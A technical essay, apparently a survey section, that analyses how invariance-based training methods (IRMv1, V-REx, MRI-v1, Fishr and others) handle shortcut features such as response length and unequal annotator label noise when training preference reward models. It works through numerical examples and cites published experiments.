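Rosenfeld and colleagues raise an objection that applies at any noise level. In their model, the stable features and the shortcuts are both normally distributed around averages that the label determines. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, a linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint is guaranteed to ignore the shortcuts only when there are more sources than shortcut dimensions. With fewer sources, some predictor that uses shortcuts also satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only stable features. The same argument applies to pairs, with the differences between the two responses' features in place of the features and no intercept in the predictor.

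Adding a second shortcut to the length example shows the problem. Suppose exactly one response in every pair uses a bulleted list. In source A, the longer response wins 90% of the time and the one with the list wins 80%. In source B, the two figures are swapped. Quality still agrees with the label 75% of the time, and all three features are independent given the label. Pooled training gives length and lists a weight of 1.79 each, and quality 1.10. By symmetry, this model has the same risk on both sources and a derivative of zero on both, so V-REx and IRMv1 leave it unchanged at any penalty weight.

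A model that uses only the two shortcuts also passes. Its risk is 0.272 and it ranks 85% of training pairs correctly, counting ties as half, compared with 0.562 and 75% for the quality-only model. The last-layer gradient would detect both shortcut models if length and lists were separate features, but not if the network had already merged them into one. Adding a third source with a different combination of percentages would generally make the shortcut models fail.

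For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even many sources may not be enough to rule out shortcuts. They construct a predictor that uses the stable features on nearly all training inputs and the shortcuts everywhere else. In high dimensions the exceptions are so rare that the penalty is almost zero, yet on sufficiently different data the predictor behaves like one trained on the pooled sources. Their construction doesn't apply directly to reward models, because a reward model scores each response separately and can't base its choice of features on the difference between the two. It can, however, base that choice on the prompt, which both responses share. A reward model that uses quality on familiar kinds of prompt and length on unfamiliar ones would have no penalty if the training data contained only familiar prompts.

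Memorisation also weakens the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis show that, under a smoothness condition, a low enough training loss forces the squared derivative to be small, whatever features the model used to reach that loss. For example, if the chosen response's reward is 5 higher than the rejected one's in every training pair, D_e is only −0.033.

### Objections to the constraint itself

Kamath and colleagues also show that the full two-level problem can select the wrong features. In a pairwise version of their example, two features each correctly predict the chosen response 65% of the time in every source when the responses differ on them. A third of pairs tie on the first feature, while the share that tie on the second varies by source. If ties on the second feature are rare in the training sources, it gives the lower training loss and IRM selects it. In a new source where nearly all pairs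 tie on that feature, the reward model is hardly better than a constant. A calibration check can't detect this risk because the feature is still right 65% of the time when the responses differ on it.

Exact constraints are also fragile with finite data. Kamath and colleagues took three sources with a common stable feature, changed that feature's agreement with the label by at most half a percentage point, and made similarly small changes to the shortcut. After that, only the zero predictor satisfied the exact constraint. IRMv1 with a moderate λ gave almost the same results as before the changes, but at large λ its solution also jumped to the zero predictor.

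For a reward model, the zero predictor is the constant reward. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that in ordinary classification, a zero output can pass the scalar check without being invariant if one label is more common than the other. When pairs are in random order, each response is equally likely to be the chosen one, so a prediction of 1/2 is correct on average in every source, and the constant reward is therefore invariant.

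### Conserving the prediction given the label

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), trace the failures of IRMv1 to the way it tests invariance. IRMv1 sets a separate condition for each source, which compares the labels with a quantity computed from the model's outputs. That quantity changes from source to source, so a model can meet every condition even if the sources disagree with each other. Requiring the derivatives to be equal across sources, instead of zero, did not solve the problem in their example.

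The alternative, MRI, keeps the average prediction for a given label the same across sources, whereas IRM keeps the average label for a given prediction the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires the average of output times label, with labels written as +1 and −1, to be equal across sources. For preference pairs, this average is the mean reward margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, written M_e.

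In general, MRI-v1 is weaker than MRI because it combines the two labels' averages into one. On pairs in random order, those averages are equal and opposite, so combining them does not make MRI-v1 weaker. MRI also assumes that each label is equally common in every source, which random ordering guarantees.

With a linear reward model, M_e depends only on the average feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. In the original length example, a length weight of w adds 0.8w to M_A and 0.6w to M_B, so the two are equal only if w = 0. The condition also rules out the model that passed the scalar check in Kamath and colleagues' example, because that model's average margins differ by 0.41. But it doesn't rule out the model that uses length and lists equally. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every shortcut from a linear predictor if there are more sources than shortcut dimensions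 and the sources are varied enough. The example with length and lists has two sources and two shortcuts, so the result doesn't apply.

Rewriting the formulas in terms of M_e shows how the three methods are related:

R_e = E_e[log(2 cosh(Δ/2))] − M_e/2

D_e = E_e[Δ tanh(Δ/2)]/2 − M_e/2

The first term in each line depends only on the sizes of the margins, so the labels affect each line only through M_e. V-REx and MRI-v1 compare sources with each other. If margin sizes have the same distribution in every source, the risks are equal exactly when the values of M_e are equal. IRMv1 instead compares each source's M_e with the average that the model's own probabilities imply for that source.

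That comparison lets IRMv1 accept sources of different difficulty. In the example with true margins of 3 and 1, the true reward function has an average chosen-minus-rejected margin of 2.72 on the easy source and 0.46 on the hard one. MRI-v1 would penalise the true reward function heavily for the difference, as V-REx does.

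## What does matching gradient variances do to a reward model?

V-REx and IRMv1 each summarise a source by a single number: its risk, or the derivative of its risk with respect to the reward scale. Fishr compares sources weight by weight. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, designed it for image classifiers. Write g_i for the gradient of the loss on example i alone, and g_e for the mean of these gradients over the n_e examples of source e. The gradient variance of the source is

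v_e = (1/(n_e − 1)) Σ_i (g_i − g_e)²,

where the square applies to each coordinate separately, so v_e has one entry per weight. If v is the mean of the v_e over m sources, Fishr minimises

(1/m) Σ_e R_e + λ · (1/m) Σ_e ‖v_e − v‖².

Each training step draws a batch from every source and computes the average risk. It then computes the gradient for each example, usually for the last layer only, and uses these gradients to estimate the variance for each source. A moving average over steps steadies the estimate. The whole network is then updated on the risk plus the penalty. The penalty also affects earlier layers, because the last layer's gradients depend on the features it receives. The penalty weight λ is zero during a warm-up period, so the network first learns to predict.

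For the last layer of a reward model, the gradient on one pair is (σ(Δ) − y) · d, where d is the difference between the two responses' features.

### Matching means instead of variances

Two earlier methods compare only the mean gradients g_e. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) proposed inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises the variance of the mean gradients across sources. In the length example, that variance is lower for the quality-only model than for the pooled one, but it isn't zero. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train good models with small batches, because the noise in each batch's mean gradient adds to the variance.

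Fish, introduced in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021), instead rewards a large inner product between the sources' mean gradients. When the inner product is positive, a small gradient step on one source also helps the other. To avoid second derivatives, Fish copies the model, takes one small step on each source in turn, and moves the original part of the way towards the copy. Shi and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, this procedure adds to the ordinary training update a component in the direction that raises the inner product. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), however, reports that the angles between Fish's updates and the sources' own gradients fluctuated considerably on two image datasets.

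In the length example, the inner product is, oddly, largest for the constant reward, which has the most left to learn. It is 0.18 for that model, 0.07 for the quality-only model and about zero for the pooled model. Ramé and colleagues object instead that both methods average the gradients first, which discards any disagreement between examples within a source.

### From gradient variance to curvature

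Fishr's theoretical case for matching gradient variances starts from weights that minimise the risk on every source at once. Suppose the weights then move in a way that changes the risk on source A by no more than a small ε. If the losses are quadratic near the minimum, the largest possible difference between the new risk on source B and A's original risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the existing gap in risk between the sources, which V-REx penalises. The second depends on curvature, and is large when some direction is nearly flat on A but steep on B.

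Making the sources' Hessians equal would keep the second part small. (The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its curvature.) Hessians are expensive, so Fishr uses gradient variances in their place, through three substitutions:

1. The Fisher information replaces the Hessian. It is the average squared gradient when the labels come from the model's own probabilities.
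2. The "empirical Fisher" replaces the Fisher information. It uses the recorded labels.
3. The variance replaces the empirical Fisher by subtracting the squared mean gradient.

The first substitution is exact for the last layer of a reward model with fixed features. The Hessian for one pair, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) · d dᵀ, does not contain the label, so its average is the same no matter whose labels are used. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) note in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that this holds for all generalised linear models, including logistic regression. Work on choosing which pairs to label relies on the same fact, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) and *Reviving The Classics* (2025).

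The second substitution is where the trouble lies. It replaces σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) with (σ(Δ) − y)². If the first response really wins with probability π, the expected value of the replacement is

σ(1 − σ) + (π − σ)(1 − 2σ).

The extra term vanishes if the model is right about the pair or gives even odds. A model that relies on a shortcut makes different errors on each source. For the pooled model in the length example, the mean squared gradient in either coordinate is 0.083 on A and 0.135 on B, while the curvature is 0.105 on A and 0.113 on B. The gap in squared gradients is about six times the gap in curvature. Most of what Fishr penalises here is therefore a difference in error, although *Moment Alignment* classes it as a Hessian-matching method. A method that matched the true Hessians would penalise the shortcut very little.

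Ramé and colleagues concede that the second substitution is "not fully justified theoretically" and say they trade guarantees for efficiency. The substitution requires the χ² divergence between the model's predictions and the true label probabilities to approach zero, which is a demanding condition. Thomas and colleagues bound the distance between the matrices by a multiple of this divergence, but they warn that the divergence tracks the loss poorly, because one example whose probability the model greatly underestimates can dominate the divergence.

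Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, say that the empirical Fisher approximates the curvature if the model is correct and there is enough data to find it. They show logistic regressions where the empirical Fisher is badly wrong even at the minimum. Those models classified at least 85% of examples correctly, while the one where the approximation worked classified 73% correctly, so high accuracy doesn't show that the approximation is good. The approximation also fails when a reward model memorises its training pairs, because the curvature on a correctly ranked pair is e^|Δ| times the squared gradient, which is about 148 times at a margin |Δ| of 5.

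As evidence, Ramé and colleagues report that after ordinary training on Colored MNIST, the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 for the classifier's weights and above 0.996 for the whole network. But cosine similarity ignores overall size, which Fishr compares between sources. In the length example, the squared gradients and the curvatures have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 on each source, yet their ratio is 0.80 on A and 1.19 on B. A stronger result is that training with Fishr on Colored MNIST cut the squared distance between the sources' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 to 0.00027. The squared gap in risk also fell, from 0.01 to 0.000004, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two reductions explains Fishr's results.

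More recent measurements also count against a fixed ratio between gradient variance and curvature. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) found that gradient variance within single layers of trained networks grows as a power of curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. They also point out that multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies the Hessian by that constant but the gradient covariance by its square.

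### The missing intercept

A second argument does not depend on curvature. An ordinary binary classifier predicts σ(w · z + b) from features z, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the intercept b is the prediction minus the label. The mean square of this gradient is the classifier's mean squared error. Ramé and colleagues conclude that the intercept's entry in the Fishr penalty is V-REx with squared error in place of log loss. (The proof uses squared gradients without subtracting the mean, which is equivalent if each source's mean gradient is zero.)

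The gradient for the weight on feature k is the same error multiplied by z_k, so for that weight Fishr compares squared errors weighted by z_k² across sources. If the feature is either 0 or 1, only the errors on examples that have the feature count. "Fishr: Invariant Gradient Variances for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" calls the method a "feature-adaptive version of V-REx".

A reward model has no intercept, so its penalty lacks this entry. Only the entries for the features remain, and each of them compares

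E_e[(σ(Δ) − y)² · d_k²]

between sources. This quantity mixes how wrong the model is with how much the two responses differ. Suppose the responses in source B differ in length by twice as much as those in A, so that the length difference is ±2 instead of ±1. A quality-only model with a weight of log 3 has a squared error of 0.1875 on both sources, but its length entry is 0.1875 on A and 0.75 on B. Fishr then penalises a model that ignores length because the datasets contain different responses. A feature on which the two responses often tie causes the same problem when the share of ties varies by source. An image classifier has these entries too, but it also has the intercept's entry, which is free of the problem.

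Adding a position-bias term to the margin restores that entry. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses choice probabilities of the form σ(η + βΔ), in which β reflects the annotator's attention. The intercept η could represent a habit of picking whichever response comes first. The gradient with respect to η is σ − y, as in a classifier. If the pairs are in random order and η is zero, this gradient averages to zero on every source, since swapping the responses reverses its sign. Its variance is then exactly the mean squared error. A developer doesn't need to train η, because the squared errors can be computed from the predictions. But a penalty built on this entry alone is just V-REx with squared error as the loss.

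None of this shows up in the original length example, because its feature differences are always +1 or −1, so every d_k² is 1 and both entries equal the squared error. The same is true of the example with length and bulleted lists. The pooled model there has equal errors on the two sources, so Fishr leaves it unchanged at any λ, as V-REx and IRMv1 do. Matching the full covariance of the gradients would detect the shortcuts, because the entry that pairs length with quality differs by 0.019 between the two sources. On Colored MNIST, where colour is the only shortcut, Ramé and colleagues found no gain from the full covariance (69.1% test accuracy, against 69.5% with the variances alone).

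### Subtracting the mean

The third substitution fails whenever a source's mean gradient is not zero, because the mean squared gradient equals the variance plus the squared mean, as Kunstner and colleagues write it. Consider again the quality-only model with a weight of log 3, with length still among the features. In the length coordinate the mean squared gradient is 0.1875 on both sources. But the mean gradient is −0.30 on A and −0.225 on B, so the variances are

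A: 0.1875 − 0.0900 = 0.0975

B: 0.1875 − 0.0506 = 0.1369.

The standard, centred form of Fishr penalises this model even though it ignores the shortcut and is equally accurate on both sources. The difference comes from the length weight that the model has left at zero, since using length would help more on A than on B. The next table gives both forms of the penalty, in thousandths:

| Reward model | Uncentred | Centred |
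|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Length only | 2.45 | 2.16 |
| Quality only | 0 | 0.39 |
| Constant reward | 0 | 1.23 |

The uncentred penalty is zero for any model with a length weight of zero, whatever its quality weight, but no choice of weights brings the centred penalty to zero. For a given positive quality weight, the centred penalty is still lowest when the length weight is zero, so it discourages the shortcut. However, it also falls as the quality weight grows. At λ = 1,000, the default value in Ramé and colleagues' benchmark code, the best quality-only model has a weight of 1.97 instead of 1.10, and gives the better response an 88% chance of winning when the true figure is 75%. But centring also penalises the constant reward, which neither V-REx nor the scalar version of IRMv1 does.

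Ramé and colleagues report that centring makes almost no difference. On Colored MNIST, with the penalty on the classifier's weights, the centred and uncentred forms both reached 69.5% test accuracy. Two features of the experiment help to explain this. First, it had two training sources of equal weight and a warm-up period. At the minimum of the pooled risk, two such sources have equal and opposite mean gradients, so subtracting the squares of those means changes both variances by the same amount, which is why the first row of the table has the same value twice. Second, the whole network was trainable. Once it stops passing colour to the last layer, that layer has no gradient for colour, and the two forms agree again.

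Neither explanation covers a frozen network with a trainable reward head and ten sources. Their results also vary more than the summary suggests. With the penalty on the feature extractor instead of the classifier, the centred form reached 73.8% and the uncentred form 69.1%. On a small linear problem with fixed features, both forms reached 93%, but the uncentred form put less weight on each of the two main shortcuts (0.9, against 1.2).

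### Lowering the penalty without changing a score

Fishr uses gradients with respect to particular weights, so its penalty depends on how the network distributes scale between layers. Dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying every head weight by 10 leaves all scores, margins and risks unchanged. But the gradient for each head weight falls to a tenth of its previous value, so the variances fall to a hundredth and the Fishr penalty, which squares differences between variances, falls to a ten-thousandth.

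The change affects neither V-REx, which depends only on the risks, nor scalar IRMv1, which depends only on the margins and labels. For a two-layer model, Wang and colleagues write both penalties in terms of the shortcut's overall weight. The last-layer version of IRMv1 has the same weakness, but its penalty falls only to a hundredth of its original value.

Gradient descent can move the model in this direction, since shrinking the features always lowers the penalty and a larger head can restore the scores. Weight decay on the head limits this. A normalisation layer that fixes the size of each response's feature vector helps only partly, because the penalty depends on the difference between the two responses' vectors. The network can still shrink that difference by giving both vectors a large shared component, which cancels from the margin. Applying Fishr to all the weights also limits the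 effect, because a larger head increases the gradients of the layers below it.

Dividing the penalty by ‖v‖² would remove the dependence on feature scale. The squared-error entry from a position-bias term doesn't need this correction, because σ − y does not involve the features.

### Computing cost

For a ResNet-50 image network with a batch size of 32, Ramé and colleagues measured these overheads relative to ordinary training:

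| Dataset | Classes | Last-layer weights | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 14,343 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 706,905 | 7.0% | 6.5% |

The Fishr paper used a software package to extract each example's gradient, and applied the penalty only to the last layer because the individual gradients of the whole network did not fit in memory. It reports that Fish multiplies ordinary training time by the number of sources, and IGA by slightly more, so training on a mixture of ten preference datasets would take ten or eleven times as long.

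A reward head has a single output, so it is smaller than either classifier. With 4,096 features it has 4,096 weights that matter, under a third of the number for PACS. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that the last layer's gradient for one example is the product of the layer's input and the error at its output. For a preference pair, the input is the feature difference and the error is a single number, σ(Δ) − y. The forward pass already supplies both, so no special software is necessary. The moving averages for ten sources take 40,960 numbers. Even the full covariance would be practical, at about 17 million entries per source, compared with 500 billion for the DomainNet classifier.

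Batch size is a more serious constraint. Computing a variance for each source takes at least two pairs from that source, so ten sources require 20 pairs, or 40 full responses, in every step. Developers who train large models often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients. That works for an average loss but not directly for Fishr, because the penalty on a batch is not the sum of the penalties on its parts.

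## What happens when one source has noisier labels than another?

The length example assumes that annotators were equally careful in both sources. The theoretical case for V-REx similarly requires equal noise floors across sources. But different people and language models label preference datasets, and some make more mistakes than others.

### Two models of label noise

In the simplest model, an annotator forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something reverses the recorded label with probability ε. If p is the probability of preferring the first response, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the probability that the dataset records that preference as

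(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

A flip rate of ε therefore multiplies the distance between p and 1/2 by 1 − 2ε. Xu and colleagues give distraction and tampering as causes of flipped labels. They also object to a fixed flip rate, because the chance of an error should depend on the pair. Their own model predicts that chance from the responses' length, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the size of the margin.

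The alternative is to give each annotator a temperature. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the true margin Δ by a number θ between 0 and 1, so the annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(θΔ). At θ = 1 the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, and at θ = 0 the annotator picks either response with equal probability.

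The two models differ most on easy pairs. With a true margin of 3, an annotator with θ = 0.5 picks the better response 82% of the time, and so does an ideal annotator whose labels are then flipped 15% of the time. With a true margin of 6, the rates are 95% and 85%. The flips limit agreement to 85% however large the difference in quality, while a low θ mostly affects close calls.

Liu and colleagues also describe an annotator who labels carefully with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. This is equivalent to the flip model with ε = (1 − θ)/2, because half of the coin tosses match the careful label. An annotator with a 10% flip rate labels carefully 80% of the time, and one with a 35% flip rate does so 30% of the time.

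*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' consistency varied continuously in a dataset called PluriHarms, with no distinct group of bad annotators whom a developer could remove to eliminate most of the noise. The paper measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme, compared with random answers from the same person. Most annotators were more consistent than chance. Because consistency varies between annotators, the noise level of a source is an average that depends on who worked on it.

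### How much agreement varies

If two annotators make independent errors with the same flip rate ε, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). This gives a rough way to turn agreement into a flip rate:

| Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 60% | 28% |

*TaP* (2025) reports agreement for 300 samples of automatically generated preference data. Human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, above the paper's reference range of 60% to 75%, and language models agreed more than 90% of the time. These figures probably make the language models look more reliable than they are, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, two models that both favour long answers will agree on many pairs that they both get wrong.

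Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with domain experts on the same items. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of MultiPref items and 8.5% of items in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. If differences involving ties are included, their majority labels differed on 23.6% of MultiPref items and 30.5% of MT-Bench items. Yet both groups' labels ranked the language models in the same order. The disagreements largely average out over a whole benchmark, but they still affect a reward model because it trains on the individual labels.

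Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report much larger differences. They ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels at odds with a trained model's predictions, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Annotator | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
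| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |

The last two figures are hard to take literally as flip rates, because a flip rate of 47.8% would leave almost no information in the labels. Pan and colleagues study models that assign a value to each response separately, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses won. A rejected answer to an easy prompt can be better than a chosen answer to a hard one even when both are labelled correctly, and a method applied to single responses may flag both.

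Filtering can also change how noisy a dataset looks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgements per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped samples where even those three were far apart. Agreement in the remaining data was high, with a weighted Cohen's κ (a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.857 and 0.897 in every subset. The lowest value came from the multilingual subset, which a different company had labelled. Its annotators often called one response only slightly better, while the other company's annotators more often gave firm preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses. In the temperature model, the cause could be a lower θ or smaller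 true margins, and the two can't be told apart from the labels alone.

### A flipped label adds the margin

Pan and colleagues prove that, for any loss, the expected risk under label noise is a weighted average of the loss against correct labels and the loss against wrong ones. For the pairwise loss this takes a very simple form, because reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the margin. Let μ_e be the mean margin on source e, counted as positive when the truly better response scores higher. If flips occur at rate ε_e regardless of the pair,

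R_e = (risk with correct labels) + ε_e · μ_e.

If two sources contain the same kinds of pairs, a model has the same μ on both and would have the same risk on both if every label were correct. Its actual risks then differ by the difference in flip rates times μ. This gap is zero for a model whose scores are unrelated to quality, because its μ is 0, and largest for a model that is both right and confident.

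The gap is smaller if flips are more common on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a margin of 0.5 and a flip rate of 50%, and the other half have a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%. The average flip rate is 35%, but the noise adds 0.325 to the risk, compared with 0.44 for a uniform 35% flip rate.

### Two sources with flip rates of 10% and 35%

The following calculation isolates the effect of noise. Sources A and B contain the same kinds of pairs, there is no shortcut, and the reward model gives the better response the same margin m in every pair. Annotators in A record the wrong response 10% of the time, and annotators in B 35% of the time. By the agreement formula, two annotators would agree on 82% of pairs in A and only 54.5% in B, so B is noisier than most human-labelled data. The risks are

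R_A = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.10m

R_B = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.35m.

They differ by 0.25m, and their variance is (0.125m)² ≈ 0.0156m². V-REx therefore adds β × 0.0156m² to the objective, which is a squared penalty on the reward scale. With the two risks summed, the best margin satisfies

2σ(−m) = 0.45 + 0.03125βm.

| β | Best margin | Predicted chance that the better response wins | Risk on A | Risk on B |
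|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 77.5% | 0.379 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 66.7% | 0.475 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 53.8% | 0.635 | 0.673 |
| ∞ | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Source A alone would support a margin of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, and source B alone a margin of log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. Once β exceeds about 13, the model is less confident than even the noisier source justifies.

This happens through the gradient weights. If the penalty switches on after pooled training, each source's risk is 0.155 from the mean at that point. At β = 10, source A starts with a weight of −0.55 and source B with 2.55, so the model begins by unlearning A's cleaner labels. A's weight rises to 0.13 as the margin shrinks. At β = 100, A's weight is still negative (−0.90) when training settles.

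*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), a study of label noise, hypothesises that negative weights may help. When a network memorises wrong labels in one source, that source's risk falls below the mean, and gradient ascent on it may then undo the memorisation. This requires the low risk to come from memorisation, but in the example A's risk is low because its labels are better.

A much smaller difference in noise is enough to matter. Flip rates of 5.3% and 11.3%, which correspond to agreement of 90% and 80%, differ by only 6 percentage points. But cleaner data also supports a larger margin, 2.41 under pooled training, so the gap in risk is 0.144, slightly more than the 0.137 gap that length caused in the original example. V-REx penalizes a gap in risk the same way whether noise or length caused it.

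So far the harm is limited, because shrinking every margin by the same factor doesn't change the rankings. In RLHF, a second coefficient usually sets how far the language model may move from its starting point. Xu and colleagues give the standard formula for the resulting model, where the reward appears only divided by that coefficient. A developer whose reward scale has fallen to 56% of its former size, as at β = 10, can therefore get the same language model by reducing the coefficient to 56% as well. This adjustment can't fix a constant reward, and the rankings do get worse once the reward model has other features it can use.

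### IRMv1 and Fishr on the same sources

IRMv1 copes with sources of different difficulty, but not with these two. On source e, the derivative of the risk with respect to the reward scale is

D_e = m · (ε_e − σ(−m)).

The derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is zero when m = 0 or when the model's predicted error rate σ(−m) equals the source's flip rate. The second condition requires a margin of 2.20 on A and 0.62 on B, so only a margin of zero makes both derivatives zero. The two derivatives differ by 0.25m, as do the two risks.

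The margin shrinks to zero less gradually with IRMv1 than with V-REx. IRMv1 also penalises a scale that is wrong on both sources at once, which at first keeps the margin near its pooled value. The best margin is 0.88 at λ = 5 and 0.75 at λ = 7, but 0.31 at λ = 8. A developer who increased λ in large steps could go from a reward model with a slightly reduced margin to a nearly constant one without seeing the models in between.

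The conflict is even more direct under the temperature model, because IRMv1 tests the best reward scale on each source, and that scale differs between the annotators. If A's annotators have θ = 1 and B's have θ = 0.5, the true reward function has the right scale for A and twice the right scale for B. MRI-v1 compares the mean chosen-minus-rejected margin on each source. With the original flip rates, that mean is 0.8m on A and 0.3m on B, so MRI-v1 also accepts only a margin of zero.

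Fishr behaves differently. Suppose the better response exceeds the worse one by d in a single quality feature. With the better response written first, the gradient for one pair is (σ(m) − y) · d. Since σ(m) is the same for every pair, only the label y varies, and the centred gradient variance is

v_e = ε_e(1 − ε_e) · d².

With d = 1, this variance is 0.09 on A and 0.2275 on B. It does not depend on the margin, so changing the reward scale cannot change the penalty. If the feature is fixed and only its weight is trainable, centred Fishr has no effect on training at any λ. If the features are trainable too, the network can lower the penalty by shrinking d. Real pairs have margins of different sizes, so the variance also includes the variation of the expected gradient from pair to pair, which training can change.

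The uncentred version uses the mean squared gradient, which differs between the sources by 0.25 · (2σ(m) − 1) · d². This difference depends on the margin and is zero only at m = 0, so uncentred Fishr shrinks the reward scale much as V-REx does. The curvature of the loss doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same on both sources. Noise affects Fishr because Fishr uses gradient variance in place of curvature.

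Published experiments show the same collapse when the noise is in the inputs. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, took the two-feature problem of Kamath and colleagues, with squared error as the loss, and added random input noise that differed between sources. V-REx with an unlimited penalty weight found the predictor that uses only the stable feature when there was no input noise. Once noise was added, both V-REx and IRMv1 ended at the zero predictor, whose loss was 0.50 on every source, compared with 0.18 for the best invariant predictor. Over a range of λ, the noise made IRMv1 rely more on the shortcut, and at higher λ its predictor jumped suddenly to zero. Jin and colleagues argue that Fishr and the methods that match mean gradients can fail too, because noise also enters their penalties.

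### When V-REx chooses the wrong variable

In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, a strong V-REx penalty left a model that predicts nothing. Krueger and colleagues found a case where it leaves a model that predicts from the wrong variable. The experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reuses a design by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which some inputs cause the target and others are effects of it. In the simplest version,

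X₁ = N₁

Y = w₁X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = w₂Y + N₂,

where N₁, N_Y and N₂ are independent normal noise. A good predictor should use X₁ and ignore X₂. In the full design, each group of inputs has ten dimensions, and there are three sources with 1,000 samples each. A noise parameter takes the values 0.2, 2 and 5 across the sources. In some settings it controls the noise in the effects, and in others the noise in the target. (The two papers describe these settings in opposite ways. The description by Krueger and colleagues, used here, is the one that fits their algebra and results.)

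The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven runs, for settings with no hidden variables and no mixing of the inputs:

| What varies between sources | Weights | IRM | V-REx | V-REx with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | Causal | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in the effects | Non-causal | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in the target | Causal | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
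| Noise in the target | Non-causal | 0.10 | 19.15 | 1.04 |

V-REx closely matched IRM on the causal weights when the noise in the effects varied. When the noise in the target varied, V-REx's error on the non-causal weights was almost 200 times IRM's. In another setting, where an orthogonal matrix scrambled the inputs, the error on the causal weights was 7.76 for V-REx and 0.04 for IRM.

The algebra explains why. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the mean squared error on a source is

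(a + w₁(bw₂ − 1))² · σ₁² + (bw₂ − 1)² · σ_Y² + b² · σ₂²,

where σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the three noise terms. If only σ₂² varies between sources, the risks can be equal only if its coefficient is zero, so b = 0. Minimising what remains gives a = w₁, the causal predictor. If only σ_Y² varies, equal risks require b = 1/w₂, and minimising the rest gives a = 0. The model then predicts the target entirely from its effect. Since X₂ contains a copy of Y, noise and all, a predictor based on X₂ can follow the noise in the target. The causal predictor cannot, so its risk differs from source to source.

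Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the variance of each source's target from that source's risk as a baseline. Arjovsky and colleagues had discussed such baselines as a way to stop noisy sources from dominating worst-case training. The correction reduced the largest error from 19.15 to 1.04, but it raised the error on the causal weights from 0.039 to 0.771 and ruined V-REx's results in the settings where it had worked.

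The same algebra suggests a reason. The variance of the target is w₁²σ₁² + σ_Y², where only σ_Y² is noise that no predictor can remove. The causal predictor has a risk of σ_Y², so subtracting the target's variance as a baseline leaves −w₁²σ₁². This differs between sources whenever σ₁², the variance of the causes, does, as in the smaller example by Arjovsky and colleagues that the experiment extends. On preference data, this baseline would have no effect. With pairs in random order, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4 on every source, however noisy the labels are.

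### Why IRM loses its advantage on preference labels

IRM succeeds in this experiment because the noise in the target averages to zero. The expected target given X₁ is w₁X₁ for any σ_Y², so the best scale for the causal predictor is 1 on every source and its IRMv1 penalty is zero. Krueger and colleagues point out that IRM requires only the expected target for given features to be the same across sources, which is a weaker condition than equal risks.

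A preference label has only two possible values, so its mean determines its whole distribution, and noise that changes its variance must also change its mean. If the label is +1 when the annotator preferred the first response and −1 otherwise, a flip rate of ε multiplies the mean by 1 − 2ε. When the first response is better, flip rates of 10% in source A and 35% in source B give mean labels of 0.8 and 0.3, so no single prediction is right for both sources.

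Suppose an annotator perceives the quality of each response with an additive random error that averages to zero. This noise still changes the mean label, because the dataset records only which response seemed better, and larger errors bring the chance of choosing the better one closer to 1/2. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, this is exactly the temperature model.

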